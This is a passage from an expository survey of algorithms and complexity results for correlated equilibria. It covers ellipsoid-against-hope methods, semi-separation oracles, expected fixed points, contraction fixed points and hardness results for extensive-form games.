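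Linear deviations make up for this weakness by being easy to write down. With 52 cards and two actions, a player has 104 weights, so a deviation is a matrix with 104² = 10,816 entries.

### Good-enough responses

Farina and Pipis separate the ellipsoid against hope from the details of correlated equilibria and state it for zero-sum games. The row player's strategies p come from a polytope P of enormous dimension, and the column player's strategies q from a polytope Q of moderate dimension N. We know that the value of the game is 0 and want a strategy p that guarantees it. The two problems are the alternatives from the section on zero-sum games:

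- (P): find p in P such that pAq ≥ 0 for every q in Q
- (D): find z = kq, with q in Q and k ≥ 0, such that pAz ≤ −1 for every p in P

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Since the value is 0, (P) has a solution, and therefore (D) has none.
2. Run the ellipsoid method on (D) anyway. If a query z is not a nonnegative multiple of a point in Q, a separation oracle for Q supplies the cut. Otherwise, find any p with pAz ≥ 0. The constraint pAz ≤ −1 for this p is then a valid cut.
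3. When the method stops, keep the responses p¹, …, pᴸ and let the row player use only mixtures of them. On this compressed version of (D), the method would make the same queries and the same cuts, so it too has no solution.
4. By the same alternative, the compressed version of (P) must have a solution. It asks only for L weights, and a linear programming solver can find them.

A *good-enough response* is a reply that reaches the target value, even if another reply would earn more. For example, the game with rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, 3) has value 0. For the query z = (1, 0), row 1 earns 1 and gives the cut z₁ − z₂ ≤ −1. The query (0, 1) satisfies this cut. Row 3 would earn 3 against this query, but row 2 earns 1, which is enough, and gives the cut −z₁ + z₂ ≤ −1. The two cuts add up to 0 ≤ −2. Normalizing their equal multipliers gives the strategy (1/2, 1/2, 0), which guarantees 0 even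 though the algorithm never evaluated row 3.

The theorem requires rational polytopes P and Q, a separation oracle for Q and an oracle for good-enough responses. It also requires a number φ such that inequalities of at most φ bits each can describe Q, and the vector pA takes at most φ bits for every response and every corner of P. The algorithm then finds an exact solution that mixes at most N responses, in time polynomial in N and φ. This time bound doesn't depend on the dimension of P, provided that each response is short to write down.

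The method makes O(N⁷φ) oracle calls. It starts with a ball of radius about 2 to the power N²φ and must continue down to a precision of about 2 to the power −N⁵φ, so one run takes on the order of N⁶φ steps. Because (D) might have been a flat set without volume, the method may have to restart in a lower dimension, up to N times.

### Fixed points as responses

Farina and Pipis apply this to games with several players by using the existence proof's contest between a correlator and a deviator. Each of the deviator's plans now consists of one linear deviation for each player, so a distribution that guarantees the correlator a payoff of 0 is an equilibrium relative to those deviations.

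Suppose the correlator knows the deviations and draws the players' strategies independently. If x is one player's average strategy, the player's expected loss from f is

g·(x − f(x)),

where g lists the expected payoff per unit of each weight against the others' strategies. This formula relies on f being linear, so that the average of the modified strategies is f applied to the average strategy. It also shows what the correlator should do, which is to choose x with f(x) = x. Every linear map of a polytope into itself has such a fixed point, and finding it is a linear program. In an ordinary matrix of actions, f is a table of switching probabilities and its fixed point is the stationary distribution that Hart and Schmeidler's argument uses.

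One more step turns the product distribution into a single pure profile. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fix the players one at a time and try all of each player's actions, which would take too long with 2⁵² plans. But by Carathéodory's theorem, a strategy with 104 weights is a mixture of at most 105 plans. At least one of these keeps the correlator's payoff at 0 or more, so it is enough to try only them.

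Best responses would be much harder to find, because the correlator would have to search all profiles for the one where the given deviations reduce the players' payoffs most. Farina and Pipis prove that this is NP-hard, even for constant deviations in two-player game trees, by encoding logical formulas in the tree. An algorithm that required best responses would have to solve a problem about as hard as choosing the best equilibrium.

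The result was the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact linear correlated equilibria in game trees. It also covers Huang and von Stengel's case, because trigger deviations are linear. In this form, the algorithm is impractical for large games. If two players each hold one of 52 cards, N is 2 × 10,816 = 21,632 and N⁷ is about 2 × 10³⁰, and the number of profiles in the game is only about ten times N⁷.

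### When the valid deviations are hard to recognise

A valid deviation must map every strategy to a strategy. For game trees, polynomially many linear constraints describe the valid matrices. A general convex strategy set may be given only by a separation oracle, in which case there may be no efficient way to check whether a matrix is valid. In December 2024, Constantinos Daskalakis, Gabriele Farina and colleagues showed that the algorithm does not need this check.

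They use a *semi-separation oracle*. For any query, it returns either a good-enough response or an inequality that all valid deviations satisfy and the query violates. It doesn't have to determine whether the query is valid. Let the strategies be the numbers from 0 to 1, and consider two queries:

- f(x) = 2x − 1/2 is invalid, since it sends 0 to −1/2. But it leaves x = 1/2 where it is, so 1/2 is a good-enough response and the oracle can return it without noticing the problem.
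- f(x) = x + 3/10 has no fixed point. It sends 1 to 1.3, which is outside the set. A valid deviation bx + c must satisfy b + c ≤ 1, and this inequality is the cut.

With this change, Daskalakis and colleagues could compute linear correlated equilibria in general convex games, where each player's strategy set is convex and the algorithm can access it only through a separation oracle.

In February 2025 Brian Hu Zhang, Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues went beyond linear deviations by allowing any deviation that is a linear combination of a moderate number of fixed features of the strategy, such as all products of up to two of its weights. This class includes the trick in the card game, playing 1 exactly when the bits differ, because it can be written as a + b − 2ab.

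Fixed points of such functions can be as hard to find as Nash equilibria. Zhang and colleagues replace them with *expected fixed points*, which are distributions for which the average of f(x) equals the average of x. For example, if f swaps 0 and 1, the distribution that assigns probability 1/2 to each is an expected fixed point, regardless of f's values between them. When payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, the player's loss depends only on these two averages, so an expected fixed point suffices.

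They find it with a second ellipsoid method inside the first. A solution to the inner dual would be a direction v in which f moves every strategy forward. Given v, they take the strategy x that is furthest forward in that direction. If f(x) is a strategy, it can't be further forward than x, which gives a cut for the inner method. If f(x) is not a strategy, f is invalid, which gives a cut for the outer method.

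The same authors carried the idea over to *variational inequalities*. Given a rule G that assigns a vector to each point of a convex set, the problem is to find a point x with

G(x)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every y in the set.

A variational inequality asks for a point x in a given set such that G(x)·(x − y) is at most 0 for every y in the set. Finding a fixed point of f is a special case, since for G(x) = x − f(x), taking y = f(x) forces x = f(x). No polynomial-time algorithm is therefore known for the general problem. An *expected variational inequality* asks for a distribution over points x such that G(x)·(x − h(x)) is at most 0 on average for every h in a set of deviations. For linear deviations, this can be solved in polynomial time for very general G. If G consists of the players' negated payoff gradients, the solutions are linear correlated equilibria.

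### A fixed point from a certificate of infeasibility

Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang (2026) reverse these roles in *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p*. Here the map f is given, and the rules G are the opponent's strategies. The map must be *nonexpansive*, meaning it never increases the distance between two points in the ℓp norm. This distance is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinate differences. Applying f repeatedly may not lead to a fixed point. For example, the map f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 has the fixed point 1/2, but starting from 0 it alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

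One player picks a distribution of points x, and the other picks a rule G and receives the average of

G(x)·(x − f(x)).

The second player may use any *monotone* rule G, meaning that (G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y, as long as each coordinate of G(x) is a polynomial of degree at most p − 1 in the corresponding coordinate of x. Putting all the weight on a fixed point holds the payment to 0.

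Any other distribution that achieves this also reveals the fixed point if f is a *contraction*, which means that for some γ > 0 the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most 1 − γ times the distance between x and y. To see why, let Q(x) be the p-th power of the distance from x to the fixed point. The gradient of Q is one of the permitted rules. By convexity, its payoff is at least the average of Q(x) − Q(f(x)), which is at least γ times the average of Q(x). So if the payoff is nearly 0, the average of Q is too, and the distribution has a point close to the fixed point. The argument needs p to be even because otherwise Q would involve absolute values and not be a polynomial.

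The dual problem is to find a permitted rule that earns at least some small ε at every x. It has no solution, since every rule earns 0 at the fixed point. To run the ellipsoid method on it, we need a semi-separation oracle. Given a rule G, the oracle runs a standard algorithm for approximately solving G's variational inequality. If the algorithm returns a solution x, setting y = f(x) in the inequality shows that G earns at most ε at x, which gives a cut. Otherwise, it returns two points at which G is not monotone, which gives another kind of cut.

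For f(x) = 1 − x and p = 2, the rules are G(x) = a + bx with b ≥ 0, and we can limit b to at most 1. If a query crosses zero at 1/4, the oracle returns x = 1/4, and the cut says that any solution must cross zero further to the right. A query that crosses at 3/4 leads to the opposite cut. The search closes in on 1/2. With ε = 0.0003, the points 0.49 and 0.51 give

- −0.02(a + 0.49b) ≥ 0.0003
- 0.02(a + 0.51b) ≥ 0.0003

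Adding the two cuts gives 0.0004b ≥ 0.0006, which is impossible for b ≤ 1. Their multipliers are equal, so the certificate puts weight 1/2 on each of 0.49 and 0.51. This distribution solves the original problem, and both of its points are approximate fixed points.

In general, the multipliers on the cuts form a distribution over the points the oracle returned, and one of these points is an approximate fixed point. A nonexpansive map that is not a contraction becomes one after mixing in a small constant pull towards some point. The running time is polynomial in the dimension, p and the number of digits of accuracy. Until July 2026, nobody had such an algorithm for any p other than 2. In another version, f need not be nonexpansive, and the algorithm returns a fixed point, two points that f moves further apart, or a point that f sends outside the set.

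### Payoffs that are not linear

An expected fixed point makes the averages of x and f(x) equal, but this rules out a gain from deviating to f(x) only if payoffs are linear. Let f map every number in [0, 1] to 1/2. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability is an expected fixed point, since x and f(x) both average 1/2. But a player whose payoff is −|x − 1/2| gets −1/2 by obeying and 0 by deviating. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, which Anagnostides and colleagues first posted in May 2026 and revised in November, studies how far the method extends to *concave games*, in which each payoff is a concave function of the player's own strategy.

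A response would now have to make deviating by f unprofitable for every concave payoff at once. The paper proves that this obstacle is real, using a game in which both players have the same strategy set and the only deviation is a contraction f. The first player's payoff is minus the distance from x to y, and the second's is minus the distance from y to f(x). If both apply f, the distance between x and y shrinks, so in an equilibrium x and y must already be close. The second player's condition then makes y close to f(y). Computing such an equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding a fixed point of a contraction in an arbitrary norm, with the payoff function in the role of the norm.

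Nobody has shown that finding the fixed point of a contraction is PPAD-hard or NP-hard. Simple stochastic games reduce to this problem, but they became much weaker evidence of its hardness in November 2026, when OpenAI released a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Shapley's stochastic games, where both players move at once, also reduce to finding the fixed point of a contraction.

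Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this obstacle when payoffs have a simple enough form. If payoffs are quadratic, their gradients are linear in x, and a response only has to defeat f for a small family of rules G. The July algorithm solves this problem. The complete method nests three ellipsoid methods: one for the equilibrium, one for the expected fixed points and one for the variational inequalities. It works for a constant number of players and any deviations built from a moderate number of features. For general concave payoffs, they can still reach accuracy ε in time polynomial in 1/ε by applying f about 1/ε times and averaging over the points visited.

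Correlated equilibria are hard to compute even for quadratic payoffs when all deviations are allowed. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) defines a *fixed set* of a function f as a finite set of points, each of which is an average of images under f of points in the set. The simplest example is a fixed point, and a cycle is another. The paper uses a game in which one player chooses x to match y, the other chooses y to match f(x), and the penalty is squared distance. In any correlated equilibrium of this game, the points recommended to the first player form a fixed set.

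The proof that fixed sets are as hard to find as fixed points replaces f with a slower map, which moves each point x only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). A cycle of k points then has a diameter of at most kα. The steps around the cycle add up to zero, and f displaces points this close together by nearly the same amount, so every displacement must be nearly zero. A single α is not enough for fixed sets that are not cycles, so the proof combines copies of the map with several values of α, and the same pattern of averages has to work for all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied this idea.

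The hardness applies when an algorithm must write out the equilibrium as a list of polynomial length, with high accuracy relative to that length. If the list may contain about 1/ε points, iterating f already gives a fixed set of accuracy ε. For polytopes with payoffs linear in each player's strategy, the unconditional result holds only for exponentially small errors. To extend it to polynomially small errors, Anagnostides and colleagues assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which states that certain circuits of arithmetic gates remain hard to satisfy even if a constant fraction of the gates may fail. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but they keep their result conditional until human experts have verified the proof.

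### What is known for game trees

Game trees are special polytopes, so hardness for general polytopes doesn't imply hardness for game trees. Learning algorithms compute approximate normal-form correlated equilibria in game trees, but halving the error roughly squares the bound on the number of rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues prove in their paper on games beyond normal form that no learner can do much better against an arbitrary opponent, even with unlimited computing power. If the player's decision tree has d leaves, guaranteeing a regret below some inverse power of d takes a number of rounds exponential in a power of d. This bound applies only to learning algorithms, so other algorithms could still be faster.

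One such algorithm exists for Markov games with a finite horizon and a fixed number of players. In the stopping game, working backwards from the last stage fails because the row player learns from the plan whether the continuation is worth 2 or 1. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore choose a correlated equilibrium at each stage in which a player's expected payoff is nearly the same whatever action the mediator recommends, such as the one that always recommends B. They find these equilibria by trying all payoff levels on a fine grid and solving a linear program for each, which takes time polynomial in 1/ε. The method requires every player to observe the state, so it doesn't apply to trees with hidden information.

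Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. They first find an extremely accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which can be done in PPAD, and then use Carathéodory's theorem to reduce it to a short list of profiles without changing any player's gain from deviating. The smallest possible gain on such a list is the optimum of a linear program, and standard determinant bounds imply that it is either 0 or larger than a known tiny number. If the approximation error is smaller than this number, the optimum must be 0, so the list supports an exact equilibrium.

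Membership in PPAD is an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. Cheval and colleagues prove a matching lower bound only when the equilibrium must be given as a short enough list of profiles. Let dᵢ be the number of independent weights in player i's strategy. With two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the list may have at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) profiles. Their algorithm is guaranteed to return a list of at most 1 + d₁(d₁ + 1) + d₂(d₂ + 1) profiles. For d₁ = d₂ = 10, the hardness result therefore applies to a limit of 121 profiles, while the algorithm may need 221.

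The proof deliberately uses a guessing game to fill most of the list of permitted profiles. A coin decides whether the players play a given matrix game or the guessing game, which has m labels. In equilibrium, the guessing game requires every pair of labels, which takes m² profiles. For a 2×2 matrix game, the proof uses 64 labels, so the guessing game takes 4,096 of the 4,225 permitted profiles. The few that remain allow almost no correlation in the matrix game, so the players' separate strategies there must be close to a Nash equilibrium.

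As of November 2026, this is the position for finding one equilibrium in a game tree with perfect recall:

| Equilibrium | Polynomial-time algorithm | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse correlated** | Yes, exact | None |
| **Extensive-form correlated** | Yes, exact (2008) | None |
| **Linear correlated** | Yes, exact (2024) | None |
| **Deviations with a moderate number of features** | Yes, to any number of digits (2025) | None |
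| **Normal-form correlated** | None known, not even polynomial in 1/ε | In PPAD; complete for two players with a short list |
| **Nash, two players, not zero-sum** | None known | PPAD-complete |

Choosing a good equilibrium is harder. Earlier in 2026, Cheval and colleagues showed that deciding whether some equilibrium has a total payoff above a given threshold is NP-complete for several kinds of correlated equilibrium in game trees. For the normal-form kind, they proved the problem PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Florian Horn then proved it EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproven assumption.
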